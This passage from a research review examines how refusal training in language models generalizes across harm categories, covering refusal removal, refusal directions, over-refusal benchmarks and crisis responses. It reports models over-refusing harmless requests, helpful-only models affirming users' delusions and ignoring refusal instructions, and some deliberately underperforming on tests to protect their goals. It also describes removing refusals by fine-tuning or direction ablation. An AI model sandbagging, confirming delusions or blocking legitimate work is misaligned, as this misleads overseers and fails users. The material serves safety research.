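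Part of this contrast comes from the choice of domains. General safety covers a wide range of harms, so its training prompts have more in common with the other domains than cybersecurity prompts do. For Qwen, the researchers could remove cybersecurity refusals by training a small set of added weights, but they had to train all of the model's weights to remove general safety refusals, which may have caused some of the wider damage. For Mistral, they used added weights in both domains, and the contrast was just as clear.

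Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to limit the damage by adding refusals from the other domains to the training data. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, from 10 to 70 percent, but bias refusals reached only 57 percent, compared with 97 percent originally. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered to only 55 percent, compared with 93 percent originally. Developers who remove one kind of refusal for a legitimate purpose, such as building a security tool, therefore need to retest all the others.

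### Must loss and gain spread alike?

Training that removes refusals for one kind of harm may affect other kinds more than training that teaches refusals does. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then respond with a refusal. If many kinds of harm share the step from recognition to refusal, training that weakens this step removes refusals for all of them. But training that only teaches the model to recognize harassment doesn't help it recognize a harmful request about pathogens.

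The reverse could also happen. A helpful-only model may already recognize many harms from pretraining and lack only the disposition to refuse them. Teaching it to refuse harassment would then supply that disposition, and it would refuse other kinds of harm too, much as in the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues. Removing refusals from a finished model might do less damage elsewhere if its developers had taught it to refuse each harm separately.

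The two experiments can't settle this because they used different starting models, training methods, harm categories and tests. A fair comparison would add refusal in each category to the same model, remove it again with the same number of examples, and record the effects on every other category. Mushtaq and colleagues did find that removing refusals in one domain can affect a second domain much more than the reverse. In Qwen, removing general safety refusals cut cybersecurity refusals by 80 points, while removing cybersecurity refusals cut general safety refusals by 7.

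### Models trained to drop refusals altogether

Developers sometimes remove refusals from every domain on purpose, for instance to test how much a model could help someone make a weapon. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a June 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programs, examined such "helpful-only" versions of Claude and Qwen models. The training often didn't remove refusals completely. For example, the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. That model and Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3 32B, often expressed regret when a user questioned them about a harmful answer they had just given.

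The researchers also trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on math problems and examples of compliance with harmful requests. The effects spread well beyond the training data. All of the examples were in English, but the Qwen models complied with harmful requests in Chinese too. They also became more willing to discuss subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, though the training included no questions about them. When the researchers used harmless examples instead, compliance with harmful requests stayed low, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the change.

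The training also had effects that were unwelcome even in a model meant to comply with everything. The models showed some emergent misalignment, or bad behavior unrelated to the training examples. They agreed with users' delusions, and they kept giving harmful answers when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told them to refuse. The goal was for the models to follow instructions, including an instruction to refuse, but training against refusal had weakened their ability to do so.

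Character training gave more coherent results. The researchers wrote a constitution describing a helpful-only assistant and trained models on questions and answers about it. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on the constitution. Compared with models trained only on compliance, the character-trained models showed less misalignment, expressed less regret and were more likely to refuse when instructed to, but they still agreed with delusions. The versions trained on documents were also more likely to deliberately do badly on arithmetic tests when a good score threatened their goals, and they sometimes still described themselves as trained to be harmless.

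Some of this coherence was specified directly rather than generalized from other training. The researchers acknowledge that they had to specify behaviors such as obeying an instruction to refuse, because these did not follow from a general description of the character. The results still suggest that removing refusals one example at a time leaves parts of the old character in place.

In the same study, researchers used harmless math problems to teach models that had only been through pretraining to follow instructions. Some of these models then often refused harmful requests, though nobody had trained them to. This may explain why training on a few hundred refusals of harassment can carry over to other harms. The training may strengthen a tendency that pretraining has already created.

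### One direction for refusal, or many?

Research on models' internal states gives a possible reason for partial transfer. If we picture a model's internal state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is an arrow in that space. To find one for refusal, researchers average the states for prompts the model refuses, average the states for prompts it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. If r is the resulting arrow, scaled to length 1, then x · r measures how far a state x lies along it. Researchers can remove that part of the state, or add more of it:

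removal: x′ = x − (x · r) r
addition: x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one direction largely governs refusal in this sense. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If every refusal depends on the same direction, training on one harm might be expected to affect all the others.

Later work complicated this account. Wollschläger and colleagues, as described earlier, found several independent directions that can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models. Some concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crime, while others cover requests that are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the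 cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

A similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Random directions are almost perpendicular, so these directions have a good deal in common. The method may exaggerate the similarity, because most of the directions come from subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. It may also understate it, because each average uses only 32 prompts, which makes it noisy.

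Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Some refusals mentioned the law, and others said that the model has no body. Joad and colleagues trace this pattern to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others that only a few kinds use.

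Removing directions gave more mixed results. On a pooled set of refused prompts, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal turned at most 14 percent of refusals into answers in Gemma, 39 percent in Llama 3 8B and 74 percent in Qwen 7B. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 kinds turned 81, 70 and 87 percent into answers, respectively. The different kinds of refusal do seem to share a component, but the direction for any one kind captures it poorly.

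### Subtracting the general harm signal

Recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, and a model may represent them separately. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for signals of harm that are specific to one category. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 harm categories. Each pair had a harmful prompt and a harmless one with similar wording, such as a request to copy a coworker's private files and a request to back up one's own. The average difference between the two prompts' internal states gives a harm vector v for the category. (A vector is an arrow with a length as well as a direction.) Pairs from all categories together give a general harm vector g. The researchers then subtracted the part of v that lies along g:

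residual = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

where ĝ is g scaled to length 1.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this works. Let the general harm vector be g = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so ĝ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the vector for privacy violations be (10, 5). The part along ĝ has length

10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10

and is therefore 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). Subtracting it leaves

(10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3)

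This residual is perpendicular to g, since 4 × 3 + (−3) × 4 = 0. It distinguishes privacy violations from harm in general.

Suppose the vector for harassment is (2, 11). Its part along ĝ is also (6, 8), but its residual is (−4, 3). The two categories therefore have the same general-harm part and differ only in their residuals. The cosine similarity between the full vectors is (10 × 2 + 5 × 11) / 125 = 0.6, so two categories can share a strong common signal and still be only moderately similar.

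Park and colleagues added the residuals to the internal states of three open models while they processed harmless instructions, then asked the models whether each instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content made the models answer yes much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. Ranking the categories by size of effect gave nearly the same order in all three models.

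The effect on refusal was less consistent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the residual for hate raised judgments of harm by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1 percent of harmless instructions, so a model can evidently represent a specific harm without refusing. The residual for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5 points but made the model refuse 7 percent.

The residuals are not entirely separate from general harm either. When the researchers added one at an early layer, the states in later layers usually pointed more strongly along the general harm vector, even though the residual was perpendicular to that vector at the early layer. Later layers seem to convert some category-specific signals into the general one. Another possible reason is that general harm occupies more than one dimension, so subtracting a single vector leaves some of it behind.

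### From internal structure to transfer

These findings fit partial transfer. Suppose that training on harassment strengthens refusal of a request in proportion to how far the model's internal state points along the harassment vector when it processes that request. In the invented example, a privacy violation would get 60 percent of the benefit, because the cosine similarity between the privacy and harassment vectors is 0.6. A harm that shared only the general signal would get some benefit, and a harm that the model didn't recognize would get none.

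This simple account can't be the whole explanation. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the account predicts that training on harassment would affect privacy as much as training on privacy would affect harassment, but removing refusals in cybersecurity and in general safety had very unequal effects. Training also changes the directions themselves, whereas Joad, Park and their colleagues added or removed directions without changing the weights. Adding a direction causes refusal, so the direction can influence the model's output, but this doesn't show that training on one harm would change the model along that direction.

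There is a further problem with timing. The models in these two studies had already been through safety training on many kinds of harm, which may have created the structure that the researchers found. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide evidence that it does reshape a model internally. They studied the weights that produce harmful answers, as opposed to refusals. For each weight W they computed

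I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is −log p(harmful answer | prompt). A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They zeroed the weights with such scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This was at most 0.001 percent of the model, or about 80,000 weights out of 8 billion.

Changing weights that researchers had identified from malware requests alone also reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content, even after the researchers excluded prompts that belonged to both the malware category and the category being tested. Models therefore use some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers. But separating these weights from those that support ordinary abilities was much easier in safety-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. In one family, Olmo 3, the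 separation emerged gradually during training. A helpful-only model may therefore have a different internal structure from the finished models in which researchers usually look for directions.

Mushtaq and colleagues come closest to linking internal structure to transfer, because they measured that structure before they removed any refusals. In Mistral's fifth layer, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the states for general safety prompts, while the general safety direction was similar to the states for all the other domains. When they removed refusals, the losses followed roughly the same pattern. They targeted only two domains, so this could easily be a coincidence. A stronger test would measure the similarities among a dozen harm categories in a helpful-only model, use them to predict how training on each category would affect the others, and only then train the models.

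## When does caution spread to harmless requests?

Models that learned to refuse harassment also refused other kinds of harmful requests, but they may have started refusing anything that looks risky, including harmless requests. Tests on harmful prompts alone can't rule this out, so researchers also need to test for over-refusal.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of over-refusal that researchers still use. It has 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some contain a word with two meanings, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process. Others involve violent figures of speech, violence in a video game, the definition of a particular crime, or a fictional character's private details. The test also includes 200 clearly unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little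 as possible, such as by replacing the Python process with a person.

The researchers labeled three models' responses by hand. They ran two of the models with and without a system prompt that emphasized safety.

| Model | Safe questions refused fully | Refused partly | Unsafe questions refused fully | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
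| Llama 2 70B | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B with system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

Llama 2 with its system prompt did best on the unsafe questions, but it also refused six out of ten safe questions at least in part. GPT-4 was nearly as strict with the unsafe questions and refused far fewer safe ones, so a model can be strict without refusing so many harmless requests. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after an early version of this study and other criticism appeared.

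Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react to certain words and miss the sense of the sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety training, but they can't check because Meta hasn't published the data. Lexical overfitting doesn't explain every case. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it wouldn't explain this for a video game or for real life, so it had evidently processed the context.

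XSTest contains only short English questions, and its creators warn that a good score doesn't prove a model does well in general. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that by September 2026, six recent models answered nearly everything in the classic over-refusal tests. This may be real progress, but the questions have been public for years, so developers could have trained on them or similar ones. Harder tests, such as ParaGuard, which uses reworded prompts, still find false refusals.

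### Do the two errors rise and fall together?

Across finished models, over-refusal and harmful compliance seem almost unrelated. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.03. OR-Bench is a large generated set of harmless requests that look dangerous, along with some toxic ones. On this benchmark, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1 percent of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the toxic ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused only 0.3 percent of the harmless prompts but answered 29.7 percent of the toxic ones unsafely. Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1 percent on both measures. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, refusing 40.7 percent of the harmless prompts and answering 11.7 percent of the toxic ones unsafely.

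With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The models also differ in how well they tell harmless requests from harmful ones, which can hide a trade-off between safety and over-refusal within each model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed single models during safety training and found that refusals of toxic prompts and of prompts that only seem toxic rose together. More training of the same kind therefore tends to increase both safety and over-refusal, while a better method can increase safety and reduce over-refusal.

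Released models differ in whether caution spreads to harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. It reports that Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Some harmless requests may also be blocked for reasons unrelated to a model's training. Anthropic uses separate safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 and expects them to stop some harmless requests. Testers measuring how far trained refusal has spread should count these blocks separately.

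### Refusal triggers

Harmful requests usually contain a lot that is harmless. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes two harmless elements, asking for help and asking for a video. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so a model may learn to refuse the harmless parts too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these parts refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

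To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt. For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They kept the new prompt only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger in three versions, each further from the original. The first changed the wording but kept all the people, objects and actions, the second could drop one of these, and the third could drop any number.

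They trained a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had already removed most refusals. Training minimized

L = α × (loss on refusing harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering ordinary prompts)

so α = 1 means training on refusals alone, and α = 0.2 gives most of the weight to ordinary prompts. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless test prompts.

| Test prompt | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Mixed data (α = 0.2) |
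|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The mixed-data column is more useful for identifying triggers than the refusals-only column, where a model that refuses 96 percent of the most distant prompts may be refusing almost everything. Training caused nearly all the refusals in the mixed-data column, since the untrained model refused at most 3.6 percent of any group. Changing the wording made almost no difference (about two prompts out of 248), but removing content reduced refusals substantially. The model seems to have reacted more to what the prompts were about than to particular words, which is a broader error than lexical overfitting.

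If triggers cause over-refusal, teaching the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues trained the model on the same refusals plus either about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, or 248 harmless examples made from the triggers.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts refused* | | | |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
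| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Math word problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| *Harmful prompts answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the untrained model's level, but here refusals stayed above that level on all five sets of harmless prompts. The model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

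The Alpaca result is also strange. The model refused 96 percent of math word problems, which triggers can hardly explain because those problems have almost nothing in common with requests for fake testimonials. That training run may simply have made the model refuse almost everything, in which case many other changes to the data might have helped too. A further test better supports the trigger explanation. When the researchers made the harmless examples from the two more distant kinds of rewrite, the model refused 55 and 60 percent of everyday requests instead of 21 percent. Harmless examples evidently work best when they closely match the harmful ones.

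### Why correct labels may not be enough

Even a model that trains on harmless look-alikes with helpful answers can go on refusing them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace this to the way training examples affect one another. For a harmless prompt x, they define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

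Each example has a gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise its loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the harmful examples. Let r be the gradient that x would have if its target were a refusal, and h its gradient with the helpful answer as target. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples then changes m by about

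Δm ≈ η (r − h) · ḡ

If ḡ has a larger dot product with r than with h, every step that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse x. In an invented example with two weights, let ḡ = (4, 0), r = (3, 1) and h = (1, 2). Then r · ḡ = 12 and h · ḡ = 4, so Δm = 8η. With η = 0.01, ten such steps raise m by about 0.8, which more than doubles the odds of a refusal relative to the helpful answer. To prevent this, training on the helpful examples must lower m by at least as much.

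In Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples aligned more closely with the refusal of a harmless look-alike than with its correct answer. The gradients of harmful examples also resembled one another, while those of harmless examples varied much more. Refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases, so their effects on the weights add up, whereas the effects of helpful answers are more scattered because the answers differ from prompt to prompt.

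The researchers' remedy, GOAL, removes from each look-alike's gradient the part that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. It also trains the model to represent harmful prompts and look-alikes differently. In their tests, they fine-tuned models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. Llama 2 7B originally failed to answer 74 percent of hard OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 34 percent and GOAL, using the same data, to 23 percent, so most of the improvement came from the look-alikes themselves. All three versions scored 96 percent on JailbreakBench's safety test. In Gemma 7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning raised the failures from 38 to 42 percent even though the labels were correct, while GOAL reduced them to 30 percent.

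These gains are only indirect evidence for the explanation, because GOAL changes only the updates from the look-alikes. It leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, so the pull toward refusal in the formula remains.

### Learning to refuse political manipulation

*Safety for Whom?* shows how easily over-refusal can be mistaken for transfer between kinds of harm. Its researchers, at Multiverse Computing, wanted a model that refuses to write propaganda and targeted political persuasion but still answers factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 requests for manipulation, had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals with an added instruction to refuse, and used a classifier to check each response. After one attempt, 19.88 percent of the prompts had no usable refusal. Because these may be the hardest cases, the researchers kept them and retried with stronger instructions, which reduced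 the share to 0.20 percent.

After four passes through these refusals, all of them to political prompts, the model refused 84.75 percent of new requests for manipulation, up from 9.47 percent. Unsafe answers on three broader collections of harmful prompts fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent. But the model's refusals of safe XSTest questions also rose, from 2 to 74 percent, so some of the apparent transfer may be a general tendency to refuse.

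A model that refused anything that sounded sensitive, but had learned nothing about harm, would produce the same pattern. This model may also have learned something general about harm, but we can't tell how much from the fall to 0.14 percent.

Runs that included harmless examples give a better idea of when caution spreads to harmless requests. On these examples, training kept the model's output close to the original model's. The table shows results for the original model and, for the trained models, averages over two runs after twelve passes. The factual political questions come from boundary pairs.

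| Training data | Manipulation requests refused | Factual political questions refused | Unsafe answers on broader tests | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5% | not reported | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and general harmless requests | 76.0% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Refusals, general harmless requests and factual political questions | 74.8% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

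Adding general harmless requests to the training data brought XSTest refusals down to 3 percent, but unsafe answers on the broader tests returned to 20.6 percent. Most of the apparent transfer disappeared along with the over-refusal, although the model still refused three quarters of the manipulation requests. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs with harmless data used a smaller set of refusals, and keeping the model close to its original behavior may also have suppressed some real transfer. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the harassment experiment of Del Pinal and colleagues with a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

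Replacing harmless answers from an outside dataset with ones Qwen3-8B had written itself cut XSTest refusals from 15.2 to 5.2 percent after four passes, but unsafe answers rose modestly. The researchers also changed how they checked the answers, so the change in who wrote them may not explain the whole effect.

### Training with boundary pairs

To teach the model where refusal should stop, the researchers generated boundary pairs, each with a harmless and a harmful prompt about the same event or institution. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously and deserves condemnation for it. Many people would consider the second prompt ordinary political speech. The researchers present the boundary as a choice for whoever deploys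 the model, so the pairs test whether a model can learn a given boundary, not whether that boundary is right.

Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data greatly reduced false refusals on new pairs. After four passes, the model refused 4.16 percent of the harmless prompts instead of 32.94 percent, but correct refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.88 to 87.72 percent. With 1,539 prompts of each kind, that is 443 fewer false refusals and 64 more harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the harm. It seems reasonable for a civics tutor but would be much harder to defend for requests about weapons.

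The improvement also stayed close to the political questions used in training, even though refusals taught on political prompts had spread to entirely different subjects. In a related comparison, which already included general harmless data, boundary prompts cut refusals of factual political questions from 53.0 to 4.6 percent but left XSTest refusals at 13.2 percent. A developer who relies on boundary pairs may therefore need them for every subject where the model is too cautious.

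The same study includes a broader correction, a set of 11,955 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training on these requests alongside refusals sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. However, this is a weak test of whether the correction carries over to new kinds of requests, because the set's 18 types include close equivalents of XSTest's ten, such as words with two meanings and questions about fictional characters' private details.

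All these results concern one topic and mainly one model, and most come from runs with a single random seed. The researchers ran a second seed for three of the training mixtures, including the one with refusals only. XSTest refusal rates differed between seeds by up to 8 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but a rise from 2 to 74 percent is far too large to be due to chance. As in the main model, boundary prompts reduced refusals of harmless political questions in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, but it still refused 28.7 percent of them, down from 82.0 percent. Its correct refusals fell from 85.3 to 81.0 percent.

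### Which part of a refusal spreads too far?

A typical refusal begins with a stock statement, such as an apology and "I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the two parts separately. They took four open models that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. Only the form of the response changed between conditions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. False refusals include partial ones.

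| Response to harmful prompts in training | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 61% | 59% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason with statement in the middle | 42% | 48% | 3% | 3% |
| Reason, then statement | 40% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement only | 52% | 56% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 29% | 40% | 2% | 6% |
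| Reason only, in general terms | 34% | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 20% | 28% | 4% | 5% |

The stock statement caused most of the false refusals. Removing it from the start of the response cut false refusals on XSTest from 61 to 29 percent in one model, and the rate fell by 24 to 28 percentage points in the other three. Llama falsely refused more often when trained on the statement followed by a reason than when trained on the statement alone. A reason that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, worked better than one that referred only to "this kind of behavior".

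Response length doesn't explain the difference. Cutting the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the stock statement, preserved most of the benefit. The pattern also held with up to 2,048 harmful prompts and in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Kim and Kim attribute false refusals to the refusal statement, but their results suggest that a predictable opening causes many of them, whatever it says. When they began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", false refusals on XSTest rose from 29 to 56 percent, even though the phrase is not a refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the original ones reduced false refusals from 61 to 45 percent. This is likely because the model can learn to produce a stock opening whenever a prompt looks dangerous, and the rest of the refusal then follows. Without a stock opening, the model has to begin by saying what is wrong with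 the request, which is difficult when the request is harmless, such as how to blow up a balloon. This explanation also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that harmful examples change the weights in similar directions.

Kim and Kim also linked the effect to particular words by adding the statement only to responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88 percent after training on reasons alone, while its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. The effects for other words were mostly smaller. Each test had only 50 questions per word, so a difference of 6 percentage points is three questions.

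Training on reasons alone reduced safety only slightly. Harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2 to 6 percent in Llama, but safety did not fall consistently on four tests that included jailbreaks. A practical drawback is that a response that only explains the danger doesn't make clear to the user that the model is declining. The training data also contained no harmless look-alikes, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropping the refusal statement would still help a model trained on boundary pairs.

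## Does learned care reach indirect pleas and groups absent from training?

A model can prevent a good deal of harm by declining dangerous requests, but someone who writes that life feels hopeless has often asked for nothing the model could decline. Avoiding the subject of suicide is not a safe default, and a model that won't engage may leave the person more alone. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) cite clinical research in which asking people about suicide did not give them suicidal thoughts, and in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it.

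To respond with care, a model has to detect the danger, take the person seriously, give accurate information about where to find help, and leave room for more conversation. It can do some of these and not others, so no single rate measures how far learned care carries over to new situations.

### Plain statements and hints

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) compared plain statements of distress and delusion with hints. A clinician wrote eight pairs of conversations. In each conversation, the user sends 12 messages, moving from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed false belief, such as being in a romance with the chatbot, and then to a harmful plan. In the explicit version of each pair, the user states the belief and the plan openly. In the implicit version, the user says less and asks for things that sound ordinary. The first three messages are the same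 in both versions.

The researchers ran all 16 conversations on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model read each conversation up to the response being judged and scored that response on three scales.

| Scale | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion confirmation, messages 4–12 (0 = challenges the belief, 1 = goes along without confirming it, 2 = agrees or elaborates) | 0.76 | 1.07 |
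| Harm enablement, messages 7–12 (0 = refuses, 1 = partly complies, 2 = fully complies) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Safety interventions per conversation, messages 7–12 (maximum 6) | 2.89 | 1.55 |

A safety intervention is a clear attempt to direct the user to professional, medical or social support. The models made one in 48 percent of the scored responses when the user was explicit, but only 26 percent when the user hinted. They never made one in 51 of the 128 conversations. Results varied more between models than between the explicit and hinted versions of the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.56 interventions per conversation, GPT-5 averaged 3.75 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.69.

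How often the models intervened also varied with the kind of harm. They intervened fairly reliably in a scenario about suicide and one about medical neglect, but less often when the danger was financial ruin, property damage, severe isolation or harm to other people. We would expect this if developers had concentrated on suicide and the resulting care had carried over only weakly to other crises. Another possible explanation is that the other dangers were harder to see in these scripts.

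Eight pairs by one clinician are a small sample, and after the third message the two versions differ in content as well as directness. A model should also intervene less often when it has only hints to go on, because most people who ask an ordinary-sounding question are in no danger. The rise in delusion confirmation is harder to excuse, because a model doesn't have to detect a crisis to avoid agreeing that coincidences are messages meant for someone.

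### What clinicians found in one model

Judd and colleagues recruited 43 American therapists and trainees with clinical experience to write messages to OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and judge its responses. They gave the participants seven risk factors for suicide, including hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression and a past suicide attempt. Each participant played fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor per message, in one of five orders, and wrote each message in their own words. After every response, the participant marked whether it named the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the client to keep talking. This produced 829 labeled responses.

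The model acknowledged the risk an estimated 85 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 68 to 94 percent) when a client's first message disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but an estimated 27 percent of the time (16 to 43 percent) when it disclosed past suicidal thoughts. Nearly every response expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, so a test that checked only for kind language would have missed the difference.

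The model evidently noticed the danger more often than the 27 percent suggests. Compared with a message about hopelessness, a message about past suicidal thoughts had 27 times the odds of getting a specific resource, but less than half the odds of an acknowledgment. The model seems to have reacted to the disclosure without naming it, which leaves the person with a phone number and no sign that their message was understood.

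As a conversation went on, the model acknowledged risk more often but invited the client to continue less often. For a disclosure of self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5 percent in the first message to 0.8 percent in the seventh. Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal from a client who discloses more and more. But the client disclosed something new in every message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more disclosures from the effect of a longer conversation. Testing seven-message conversations about a harmless subject would show whether invitations also become less frequent there.

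The labels are also limited because only the participant who wrote each message judged the response to it. In an earlier study that used the same five criteria, clinicians agreed least about whether a response named the danger, which is the criterion used for the 85 and 27 percent figures.

### Telling a model what a message means

A model could fail a distressed person because it doesn't recognize the danger or because it can't respond to it properly. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tried to separate these causes by giving models different kinds of help. They collected about 3,250 public posts from three datasets, one from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and two of social media posts that annotators had labeled as self-harm. Eight models responded to each post under four conditions. In the first, they received only the post and a request to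 be kind and helpful. The second added labels for the post's content, such as "loneliness" or "self-harm". The third instead added a protocol, which the researchers had developed with clinicians, for responding at three levels of concern. The fourth added both the labels and the protocol.

One judge model classified each response by whether it engaged with the person. Another checked it for 29 faults, including overlooking signs of distress, giving wrong information, affirming a harmful belief and sounding too certain. A response with at least one fault counts as risky. The table gives the results for the Reddit posts.

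| Model | Refused, post only | Risky, post only | Risky, labels | Risky, protocol | Risky, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
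| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

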